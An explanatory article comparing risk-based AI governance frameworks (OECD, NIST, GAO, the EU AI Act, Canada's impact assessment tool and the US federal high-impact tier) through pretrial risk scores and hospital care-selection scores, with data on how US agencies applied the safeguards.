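# Risk-based AI governance frameworks in criminal justice and health care

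## What risk-based AI governance frameworks are

An AI governance framework is a set of rules or guidance on how organisations should build, buy and use artificial intelligence. Some frameworks are statutes, and others are voluntary. A risk-based framework sorts AI systems by the harm they could do and sets stricter requirements for the riskier ones. For example, it imposes many requirements on software that helps a judge decide whether to jail someone, but few or none on a spam filter. Criminal justice and health care feature heavily in these frameworks because a wrong output in either field can deprive a person of their liberty or damage their health.

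A common definition of an AI system comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich countries. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other content.

### Basic terms

A county court might use a pretrial risk score, which estimates the chance that a released defendant will miss court or be arrested again. A hospital might use clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians predictions or recommendations about a particular patient. For example, the software might warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company that develops such a system and supplies it under its own name is the provider, and the court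 and hospital that use it are deployers. Frameworks give them different duties because the provider knows what data it trained the system on, while the deployer sees how staff use the output.

A risk tier is a class of AI systems subject to the same duties because a legislator or regulator judges that they pose similar risk. These duties usually fall under four pillars: accountability, transparency, fairness and security. The *AI Risk Management Framework*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023), discusses all four.

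Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation answers for how the system works and for the consequences of its use. If the court's score draws on another person's criminal record, someone has to correct the error, and the defendant needs to know whom to ask. In the hospital, accountability might mean a named committee that reviews missed cases and can switch the alarm off.

Transparency concerns how much people can find out about an AI system and its outputs, and NIST includes people who do not realise they are dealing with one. A defendant may want to know that a score exists, what went into it and how to contest it. For a nurse, it is more useful to know how often an alarm gives false warnings.

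The fairness pillar concerns harmful bias and discrimination. The court's score might wrongly flag Black defendants more often than white ones, and the hospital's alarm might miss sepsis more often in one group of patients than in another. Fairness is at issue in the best-known dispute in each field, over the COMPAS risk score in US courts and a care-management algorithm in US hospitals. NIST does not consider balanced predictions enough for fairness, because a system can treat demographic groups evenly and still exclude people with disabilities.

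Security means keeping a system and its data confidential, intact and available. Criminal justice agencies and health care providers hold records that could seriously harm people if leaked, such as sealed juvenile files and psychiatric notes. AI adds less familiar threats, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing.

The pillars depend on one another. Nobody can hold an organisation to account for a system that outsiders cannot inspect, and it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is fair. The pillars can also conflict. For example, NIST notes that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which can in turn affect fairness. A hospital with few patients from a minority group could face this problem. Analysis can reveal such a trade-off, but people have to decide which value to prioritise.

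### Origins in food safety and finance

Regulators used risk to decide where to focus long before they turned to AI. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) traces the popularity of this approach to Britain in the 1990s, when many people blamed over-regulation for holding industry back. Policymakers presented risk-based regulation as a way to direct scarce resources to where they mattered most and give other firms more freedom. From the early 2000s, the approach spread through food safety, environmental protection, medicine and banking.

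Meat inspection in the European Union is one of Fry's two main examples. Farmers and abattoirs must share information about food risks with each other, and when an examination of an animal or carcass points to a risk, a further examination follows. The people at risk are consumers, and the measurable sign of risk is the presence of bacteria such as *Salmonella*. Fry suggests that the mad cow disease scandal may explain why the sector adopted this model.

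The other example is the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees banks, insurers and most pension funds. It adopted a risk-based approach in 1999. The authority accepts that some failures will happen and tries to make them less likely. It expects institutions to have three "lines of defence". Business managers identify and control the risks in their own work, separate risk specialists challenge them, and independent reviewers check every year whether everyone complied. Every three years, the reviewers also judge whether the arrangements are adequate.

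The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) applies the same thinking in its framework for bank examiners on "Super Intelligence", the federal government's current name for AI. Its main principle is that controls could tighten as the consequences of failure or misuse grow, and that the system's technical sophistication matters less. A simple rule-following program with authority to start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The same principle applies in the courts, where a pretrial risk score may be a short sum of points that a clerk could work out by hand, but can still affect who is held in jail.

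### What "risk-based" means

Scholars do not agree on a definition. The nearest thing to common ground that Fry finds is a list of five tasks from Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, two scholars of regulation. A risk-based regulator has to:

- define who or what is at risk;
- decide how much risk is tolerable;
- assess the risk;
- sort it into categories;
- tie those categories to institutions and resources.

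Writers use the term "risk-based" in different ways. Some apply it to regulation in which risk assessments set the standards of conduct that firms must meet. Others use it for a regulator that tailors its own behaviour to each case, or for an organisation's internal system for managing risk. In the usage Fry finds most common today, risk means a threat to the regulator's own objectives. Under that definition, an AI harm that falls outside every regulator's objectives may never count as a risk.

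Risk-based regulation varies as much in practice as in theory. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom all worked under the same EU food rules, yet Fry reports that they scored risks by very different methods and reached different results. Fry concludes that "risk-based" is a label for a loose family of practices. Readers can therefore infer little from that label about whom an AI framework protects or how strictly.

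### The reasoning for tiers

The conventional formula is short:

risk = probability of harm × severity of harm

An error that keeps someone in jail for a month in one use out of a thousand is a much larger risk than an error that wastes a minute of someone's time in one use out of a hundred, although it happens a tenth as often. A regulator with a fixed budget prevents more harm by focusing on the larger risk, and the makers of harmless software save the cost of compliance. Tiers are a rough way to weigh likelihood and severity together. A legislator assigns whole kinds of use to a class, so that nobody has to do the calculation for every product.

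The Australian government reasoned this way in a 2024 interim response to a public consultation, which Fry describes. It saw no need for extra safeguards on AI that sorts parcels, and proposed a high-risk class that would include medical devices, law enforcement and the administration of justice. It also acknowledged that its proposed framework might measure risks badly, miss those that depend on context, or overlook the unpredictable risks of the most advanced models.

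Those weaknesses arise because the formula needs numbers. Fry objects that the EU AI Act defines high-risk systems by their function and setting, with little explanation of how anyone estimated the probabilities. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) explain in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* that such estimates are hard to make because the historical record is thin, the models change quickly, and their behaviour in tests does not always predict behaviour in use. They describe an alternative in which governments spend less effort on prediction and more on reducing vulnerabilities and stopping harm from spreading. Fry goes further and argues that "risk" is the wrong word when both the harm and its probability are unknown.

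This criticism is strongest for general-purpose AI, such as a large language model that people can direct to many tasks. It is weaker for a pretrial risk score or a sepsis alarm, because those systems produce the same kind of output thousands of times and a deployer that keeps good records can count many of the errors. Deciding which errors matter, and to whom, is harder. As Fry stresses, any ranking of harms contains a value judgement, usually made by people in powerful positions. Fry's example is an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that disproportionately returns pictures of Black women, which Fry considers a serious harm that the tiers fail to recognise.

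### The pillars in three frameworks

The OECD's Recommendation was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It contains five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations for national policy. Two years later the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an accountability framework with 31 practices grouped under governance, data, performance and monitoring. GAO wrote it with auditors in mind, so each practice comes with questions to ask and procedures to follow. NIST's framework of January 2023 names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and organises risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

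The four pillars run through all three under different names.

| Pillar | OECD | GAO | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | A principle of its own, including traceability and risk management | Practices on roles and responsibilities, human supervision and traceability | "Accountable and transparent" |
| Transparency | "Transparency and explainability" | A governance practice: outsiders can get information on design, operation and limits | "Accountable and transparent"; "explainable and interpretable" |
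| Fairness | Part of the principle on human rights and democratic values | Two practices on bias, one for data and one for performance | "Fair with harmful bias managed" |
| Security | "Robustness, security and safety" | A data practice on security and privacy | "Secure and resilient" |

All three recommend that organisations manage risk themselves and take more care when the stakes are higher. NIST, for example, advises developers and deployers to consider adjusting their transparency and accountability practices proportionately when life and liberty are at stake. None of the three sorts AI systems into fixed tiers. Fixed tiers come from laws and government policies, which need a clear line between those who must comply and those who need not.

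The OECD has revised its text twice. In November 2023 its Council updated the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. In May 2024 the OECD made broader changes, including a new recommendation for mechanisms that let people override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. By then 47 jurisdictions had endorsed the principles, according to the OECD's account of the update, *Evolving with innovation*.

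NIST is still revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction does not mention bias or discrimination, but the 2023 text explains fairness partly in terms of equity, so the revision could affect the fairness pillar. NIST has also added to the framework, with a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note on critical infrastructure in April 2026.

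### Law, policy and voluntary guidance

Frameworks with nearly the same wording can have very different legal force. The EU AI Act is binding law that bans some uses, sets strict duties for others, and applies to private companies as well as public bodies. Government policies, such as Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which Fry discusses, and the US federal rules for "high-impact" uses of AI, bind a government's own departments. They affect private vendors mostly through agencies' purchasing terms, and a new administration can usually rewrite them without passing a law.

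Several risk-based frameworks are guidance without legal force. NIST describes its framework as voluntary and not specific to any sector. The OECD's Recommendation is not legally binding, although governments that sign up to it make a political commitment to do their best to follow it. GAO's framework gives auditors criteria for assessing agencies, but an agency that falls short of them has not broken a law by doing so. A defendant who learns that a court's risk score departs from NIST's guidance, for example, has no legal claim on that ground alone.

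### Rights or risks

The main objection in principle is that nobody should weigh rights as risks. Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé (2021) made this objection in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, two months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. They wrote for the digital rights group Access Now, and their model was the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which they regarded as built on rights. They thought the Commission was about to replace such protection with "a mere risk mitigation exercise" by companies that stood to gain from the technology. A right belongs to each person, so a low average rate of harm does not answer the complaint of someone whose right a system has violated. Leufer later argued, in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, that this shift weakens the Act's protection of human rights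 and that other countries are likely to copy it.

Defenders of tiers reply that the top tier can be a ban. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that measuring risk and protecting rights are compatible. On this reading, lawmakers first look at a system's purpose and balance the rights of the people it affects against legitimate aims, including a company's freedom to do business. A use that poses an excessive risk to rights is unlawful, as with emotion recognition in the workplace. European law already balanced rights against other interests in this way before the AI Act.

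Another criticism questions the contrast between rights-based and risk-based regulation. *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) presents both the GDPR and the AI Act as tools for managing systemic risk that use the language of rights to disguise that purpose. If that is correct, the model Access Now defended was more fully based on rights than any Europe has had.

The Act's bans answer Access Now's complaint only for the banned uses, and even those have exceptions. For instance, police may not use live facial recognition in public spaces except for purposes such as finding missing persons or preventing a terrorist attack. For high-risk systems that stay legal, the Act requires a risk management process that, as Fry describes it, includes identifying risks to fundamental rights and estimating how likely they are. Much of that work falls to the provider, which wants to sell the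 system. Access Now's complaint was largely about who weighs the risks, which banning other systems does not address.

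## How a system is placed in a risk tier

Governments sort AI systems into risk tiers in different ways. The EU AI Act relies mainly on lists of products and uses. Canada's federal government scores the answers to a questionnaire, and the US federal government looks at how much a decision depends on the AI's output. A pretrial risk score and a hospital score help show how much the choice of method matters. The hospital score selects patients for extra care, such as regular calls from a nurse, in a programme with too few places for everyone who might benefit.

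### The EU AI Act: lists of products and uses

The Act has four levels of risk. It bans uses that pose an "unacceptable" risk. High-risk systems are legal but must meet the strictest requirements. Limited-risk systems mainly have to meet transparency requirements, such as marking AI-generated content, and the Act places almost no requirements on everything else.

A provider can find its system's level by answering five questions in order:

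1. Is it an AI system at all?
2. Does Article 5 ban the practice?
3. Is it a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside check under existing EU safety law (Article 6(1) and Annex I)?
4. Does its intended purpose include a use on the Act's own list (Article 6(2) and Annex III)?
5. If the use is on that list, does an exemption apply (Article 6(3))?

The Act's definition of AI closely follows the OECD's, so it may not cover a program that only carries out rules written by people and infers nothing.

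The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect in December 2026.

The ban most relevant to criminal justice covers predictions that a particular person will commit a crime, if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a page of worked examples, treats reoffending scores for detained or convicted people as legal, because verifiable facts already link these people to a crime. Defendants are therefore protected only by the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

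Annex I lists EU product safety laws, including the one on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product under one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product requires a third-party conformity assessment. In this assessment, an outside body checks before sale that the product meets legal requirements. Some of the laws let manufacturers follow official technical standards instead of going to an outside body, and manufacturers keep that choice when their product contains high-risk AI.

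The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed the meaning of "safety component", because legislators thought the old definition was unclear and could cover too many systems. Now a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Functions that solely offer convenience, automation or better performance do not count. In a drug infusion pump, for example, AI that stops the flow when it detects a dangerous dose would have a safety function, but AI that only rearranges the display would not. The definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, so a provider cannot keep such a component out of the tier by describing it as a convenience.

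Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the specific uses listed count as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Software that forecasts where burglaries are likely is not listed because it makes no prediction about an identifiable person, although it may lead to more police being sent to the same streets. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses that meet conditions in the Act.

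A provider can exempt a system that has a listed use if the system meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a report;
- it compares finished human decisions with past patterns, and does not replace or influence them without proper human review;
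- it prepares for an assessment, for example by assembling a defendant's previous convictions into a file.

Some systems are exempt from the high-risk tier on the reasoning that they do not materially influence the outcome. A system that profiles people can never use this exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or likely behaviour. Almost any score that ranks people by what may happen to them is profiling, so in practice the exemption mostly applies to office tools. Adding a human reviewer does not lower the tier, because human oversight is itself one of the duties for high-risk systems, and the Commission does not accept it as a reason to avoid those duties.

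### Start dates, standards and guidelines

The duties for high-risk systems have not started. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. The European Union's amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The EU said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that compliance could have cost much more without the delay.

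A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to have met the corresponding duty. Otherwise, it has to work out for itself what counts as, for example, adequate accuracy. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026. The rest were still in development.

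The Commission's guidelines on classification were also late. They were due in February 2026, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, but the draft appeared on 19 May. The Commission invited comments on the draft, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, until 23 July, ahead of formal adoption. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

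Many existing systems have even longer to comply. If a system was lawfully on the market before a cut-off date, the high-risk duties do not apply to it until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling identical copies. The European Commission's draft gives a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A court could therefore use an old risk score for several more years before the duties apply.

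### Canada: a score from a questionnaire

Canada uses a scored questionnaire. Federal departments that automate all or part of an administrative decision must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The version dated May 2026 has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 questions about mitigation (the steps a department takes to manage the risk), worth up to 77 points.

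Questions about data carry up to 55 of the risk points. Questions about the effects on people and the environment carry up to 52, and they cover harm to rights, health and economic interests, how long a decision lasts, and whether anyone can reverse it. The single question about the type of decision carries only 8 points.

The calculation has two steps:

- current score = raw risk score, if the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum; or 0.85 × raw risk score, if it is 80% or more
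- score percentage = current score ÷ 169 × 100

| Level | Impact | Score percentage |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department needs at least 62 mitigation points to get the full reduction and gets none with fewer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hospital score has 95 risk points, which is 56% of the maximum, or Level III. With enough mitigation points, its current score falls to 80.75, or 48%, which is Level II. A pretrial risk score with 130 risk points would drop from Level IV (77%) to Level III (65%). A system with all 169 risk points would stay at Level IV even with the full reduction.

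The level determines some of a department's duties, such as the type of peer review and how much people must be involved in decisions. These duties can be very light at Level I. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps to prioritise employment insurance claims record 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points. The mitigation score was too low to reduce the risk score, but the system was still placed in Level I, so it needed neither peer review nor the government's standard analysis of effects on different groups of people.

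Departments answer the questions at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and then publish the final results. They must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. If a department later adds the safeguards that the system's level requires, the level stays the same until staff complete a new assessment.

### The United States: the "principal basis" test

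*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), issued by the White House budget office, directs US federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights, privacy, health, safety, and access to housing, credit, jobs and government services.

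Agency staff first check whether the use is on the memorandum's list of purposes presumed to be high-impact. If it is, an official can still conclude that it does not meet the definition of high-impact, but must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. The agency then publishes a summary of that conclusion, and the chief AI officer can reverse it at any time. A use that is not on the list is also high-impact if it meets the definition.

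A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. The memorandum does not say how to determine whether a system's output is a principal basis for a decision. A judge might read a risk score alongside a police report and the defence's arguments, and there is no agreed point at which the score becomes a principal basis for the ruling. One way to find out would be to check whether the ruling changes when the score does, but the test does not require this.

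### The two examples under each method

| | EU AI Act | Canada | US federal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides the tier | The intended purpose | Points for risk, with a possible reduction for mitigation | The role of the output in a decision |
| Who does the sorting | The provider | The department planning to use the system | The agency using the system |
| Pretrial risk score | High-risk, with no exemption | Any level, depending on the answers | Presumed high-impact |
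| Hospital score for extra care | High-risk in some settings | Any level, depending on the answers | Presumed high-impact |

The pretrial risk score is easier to place. The European Commission considers a very similar system, which criminal courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending, to be high-risk. It rules out the exemption because the system profiles people. A score that predicted only missed court dates would be harder to place, because the relevant entry on the list is about offending. Such a score might instead come under the entry for systems that assist judges. The US memorandum names bail, pretrial release and pretrial detention, so a federal agency would have to start from the presumption that the pretrial risk score is high-impact.

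That presumption would not help most American defendants, because the memorandum binds federal executive agencies and most criminal cases are in state and local courts. Canada's questionnaire is for administrative decisions in federal departments, so it does not cover a judge's ruling on bail. Of the three, only the EU's rules apply directly to an ordinary criminal court.

The hospital score could enter the EU's high-risk tier in two ways. First, if its supplier sells it for a medical purpose, such as predicting disease, it may be a medical device that needs an outside check. How far the Act's duties should then apply on top of medical device law is disputed. Second, it could fall under Annex III, which covers systems that public authorities, or contractors acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including health care.

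The European Commission's draft guidelines treat software as high-risk if it divides scarce home-care hours among eligible people, but not if it only identifies people who need preventive care and nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them. The nurse programme has too few places, so its score is used to prioritise patients, which would make the software high-risk in a public hospital. Identical software could fall outside Annex III if a private hospital used it for its own programme, even though patients there would face the same errors.

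The US list includes patient risk assessment, so the score would be presumed high-impact in a federal veterans' hospital. If nurses there reviewed every patient independently and looked at the score only afterwards, an official might reasonably conclude that it was not a principal basis for the choice. This change would not affect the EU classification as long as the system's intended purpose stayed the same. In Canada, it could change some of the answers and therefore the number of points.

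The methods also differ in what they count as AI, which matters for pretrial risk scores that only add up a few points. The US memorandum says that no system is too simple to count, yet it excludes systems that only follow rules defined by people. A score would probably count if its weights came from a statistical analysis of past cases, but might not if a committee chose them, although a defendant could not tell the difference. Canada largely avoids this problem because its rules cover automated decision systems whether or not they learn from data.

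Differences between the lists can matter as much as differences between the tests. The EU's law enforcement list omits place-based crime forecasts and gunshot detectors, whereas the US memorandum presumes that crime forecasting and the detection of weapons or violent activity are high-impact when they are a principal basis for an agency's actions.

### Why sorting is unreliable

Classifying real systems has proved difficult. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in business, assessed 106 systems under the draft EU Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% to be low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. Legislators have since finalized the Act's wording and exemptions, and the Commission's draft guidelines cover many borderline cases. This should make some of the unclear cases easier to classify, but several causes of error remain.

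The EU's AI Act relies on a system's intended purpose, which it defines as the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A supplier could sell a hospital a scoring system for forecasting costs, and the hospital could then use it to choose patients. Under the Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. But the hospital may not realise it has done this, and may lack the information about training data needed to fulfil those duties. The US and Canadian methods reduce this problem because they are based on what the agency or department actually plans to do with the system.

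All three methods rely on organisations to classify their own systems, which they usually want to sell or use. An EU provider that claims an exemption must document its reasons and register the system in a public database. Authorities can ask for the document, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. However, the 2026 amendment reduced the information that providers must register, and a provider that decides its system has no listed use does not have to register it. If that decision is wrong, an authority would have to find out in another way, such as through a complaint.

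The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that Canada's process also relies on self-assessment. This is a bigger problem because staff are instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. A department that knows little about a vendor's data could therefore get a lower risk score than one that investigated and found problems. Under the same instruction, the department gets no points for mitigation it cannot confirm, but that can affect the result by 15% at most.

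Sharp thresholds can also give similar systems very different duties. In Canada, a single mitigation point can move a system down a level. The European Commission's draft exempts a chatbot that tells an official facts about an applicant for health care benefits, such as their age, but classes a chatbot as high-risk if it answers the official's legal questions about a particular application. The draft also exempts software that summarises medical reports for these decisions, provided the official reviews the relevant information in the originals. But a busy official may read only the summary, and if it leaves out a symptom, the software has influenced the decision.

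Providers could exploit these thresholds by dividing a high-risk system into parts that each look harmless. To prevent this, the Commission assesses the parts together if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person. It applies the same reasoning to AI agents that carry out a task through a series of linked actions.

General-purpose AI is the hardest to place in a risk tier because it has no fixed use. A hospital manager could ask a chatbot to rank patients for extra care, and a court clerk could ask it whether a defendant is likely to flee, even if the provider intended neither use. Under the European Commission's draft, a system that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. A line in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes those uses. Taken literally,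 this would make many popular chatbots high-risk. Providers can avoid this by clearly ruling out the uses in Annex III, but then much depends on whether hospitals and courts respect the restriction. An employee can break it with a single prompt, and there may be no record that AI was used in the decision.

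## How US federal agencies applied the high-impact tier

US federal agencies have already had to meet their high-impact duties, while the EU's high-risk duties have yet to begin. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) created the high-impact tier in April 2025 through memorandum M-25-21. OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put the tier's safeguards in place or stop using any system that lacked them. Many of the safeguards came from a Biden administration policy of March 2024, so agencies had about two years to prepare for them.

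### The safeguards and the exceptions

Vought, the OMB director who signed the memorandum, set seven minimum practices. For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks;
- complete an impact assessment;
- monitor the system for poor performance and harmful effects;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
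- offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The impact assessment has to cover the system's purpose, the quality of its data, its costs, and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. Nobody outside the agency has to check it. If a vendor keeps its code and data secret, the agency must test the system another way, such as by sending it queries and examining the outputs.

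Two exceptions let an agency keep using a system that lacks some of these safeguards. The first covers pilots of limited scale and duration that the agency's chief AI officer has certified. People should be able to opt out of a pilot when possible, and the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable. Second, the chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system after concluding in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, certify every year that it is still valid, and publish a summary.

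The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so enforcement falls to OMB and the agency's own officials.

### What agencies reported

Most agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, but the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The 2025 inventories list 3,611 uses, of which 445 are high-impact. Agencies presumed another 110 to be high-impact but decided they were not. These totals come from *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a public register built from OMB's data file.

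| Agency | All reported uses | High-impact uses | High-impact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| All agencies | 3,611 | 445 | 12% |

For each safeguard, the register has no answer for about 71% of the 445 high-impact uses. That makes compliance look worse than it was, because the 445 include pilots, retired systems and systems still in development, while OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires answers only for fully deployed uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) provides a fairer measure, finding that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked at least some of the required information. OMB last updated its file on 14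 April, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), so neither figure reflects what agencies published later.

Agencies had established appeal processes less often than any other safeguard. Only 16 of the 445 uses had one, and agencies answered "not applicable" or something similar for another 34.

### Health care and law enforcement

The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans, did the most to document its safeguards. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the department filled in all nine required fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. These include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. The department also retired four other high-impact uses or moved them back to development. More than half of its 215 high-impact uses were not fully deployed, so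 it did not yet have to fill in the fields for them.

Law enforcement agencies were further behind. The FBI had nine high-impact uses in its 2025 inventory, including biometric matching and software that tracks vehicles across locations. None had a completed impact assessment, as Hansen reported for the technology news site MeriTalk, and work on monitoring and fail-safes was still under way. Other parts of the Justice Department were in a similar position. The department also withheld some details, citing existing limits on information sharing. OMB allows this when disclosure would conflict with the law, but an agency may not withhold an entry just to avoid embarrassment.

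When FedScoop checked shortly after the April deadline, the Justice, Homeland Security and Health departments had posted no updates. A partial government shutdown had affected Homeland Security for more than 50 days, although Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, pointed out that agencies had known the deadline for a year. Homeland Security published an update in July. It is unclear whether Justice or Health has done the same.

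Health and Human Services reported more AI uses than any other department but, puzzlingly, only two high-impact ones. Some of the gap between it and Veterans Affairs probably reflects their different work, since Health and Human Services mostly funds, regulates and researches health care, while Veterans Affairs treats patients. However, Health and Human Services also runs large public insurance programmes, and OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes allocating care under public insurance. A strong compliance record at one health agency is therefore little evidence of how the other decided which systems needed safeguards.

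### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that immigration officers use to identify people by comparing their faces and fingerprints with government records. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), both part of the Department of Homeland Security, began using it in May 2025, a month after OMB issued its memorandum.

Homeland Security put the app in the high-impact tier for both agencies. But FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that in January 2026 ICE had not finished its impact assessment or identified the app's potential effects. ICE also had not finished its monitoring process or established a fail-safe or a way to contest a match. A wrong match could lead officers to detain the wrong person, and an agency should assess that kind of risk before officers start using the app.

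The memorandum calls for an impact assessment before deployment, but it gave agencies a year to document their safeguards. Officers could therefore use the app for about eleven months before the duty to stop applied, and Homeland Security was still using it shortly after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that the July update filled in most of the missing information about the department's high-impact uses. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, asked what had happened with those systems between April and July.

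### Reclassification and the human decision-maker

An agency can avoid the safeguards by deciding that a system is not high-impact. Around the deadline, the Energy Department reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reclassified a records management system. The EPA described its review as a routine check of each system's status and risk. These changes may well have been correct, since such office tools rarely determine what happens to a person.

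Downgrades in law enforcement are harder to explain as administrative corrections. Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those classified as affecting rights or safety under the Biden administration's rules, 175 became high-impact and 32 did not. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department law enforcement uses, and the downgraded systems included one that helps FBI field offices prioritise threats. For more than half of the downgrades, agencies reasoned that the AI's output was not the principal basis for a decision.

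Homeland Security relied heavily on the same reasoning. In January it listed 51 high-impact uses and another 46 that it had presumed to be high-impact but then excluded from that tier, usually because the AI only supported a person's decision. One of the excluded uses was ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that extracts information for deportation officers from records such as warrants. The department argued that ELITE produced only standardised address data and was not a principal basis for decisions about anyone.

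The department made a similar argument for border surveillance towers that detect people, saying that the AI "merely alerts" agents to things it was trained to detect. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, replies that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. Froude overstates the case by suggesting that Homeland Security has kept its immigration enforcement tools out of the high-impact tier. Mobile Fortify and several others are in it. But the tower example shows how a system can shape an outcome long before anyone makes the formal decision. Agents may decide on their own whether to arrest someone, but might never have met that person without the alert.

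In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, set out the most careful version of the agencies' argument in its advice on hiring, which FedScoop described in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). OPM acknowledged that human oversight alone does not take a system out of the tier. But it argued that if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the AI's work, that review supplies the justification for the decision. OPM thought that agencies had been too cautious and were missing out on better hiring. Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool could summarise and recommend candidates, and so strongly affect who gets a job, without any of the minimum safeguards.

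Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, suggested a simpler test in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Officials would ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. This test would be easier to apply but would also cover systems that barely affect the result.

OPM's argument depends on officials having time for a genuine review. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the Agriculture Department considered this unrealistic after staff cuts. Researchers have also run experiments to test whether reviewers with enough time judge independently.

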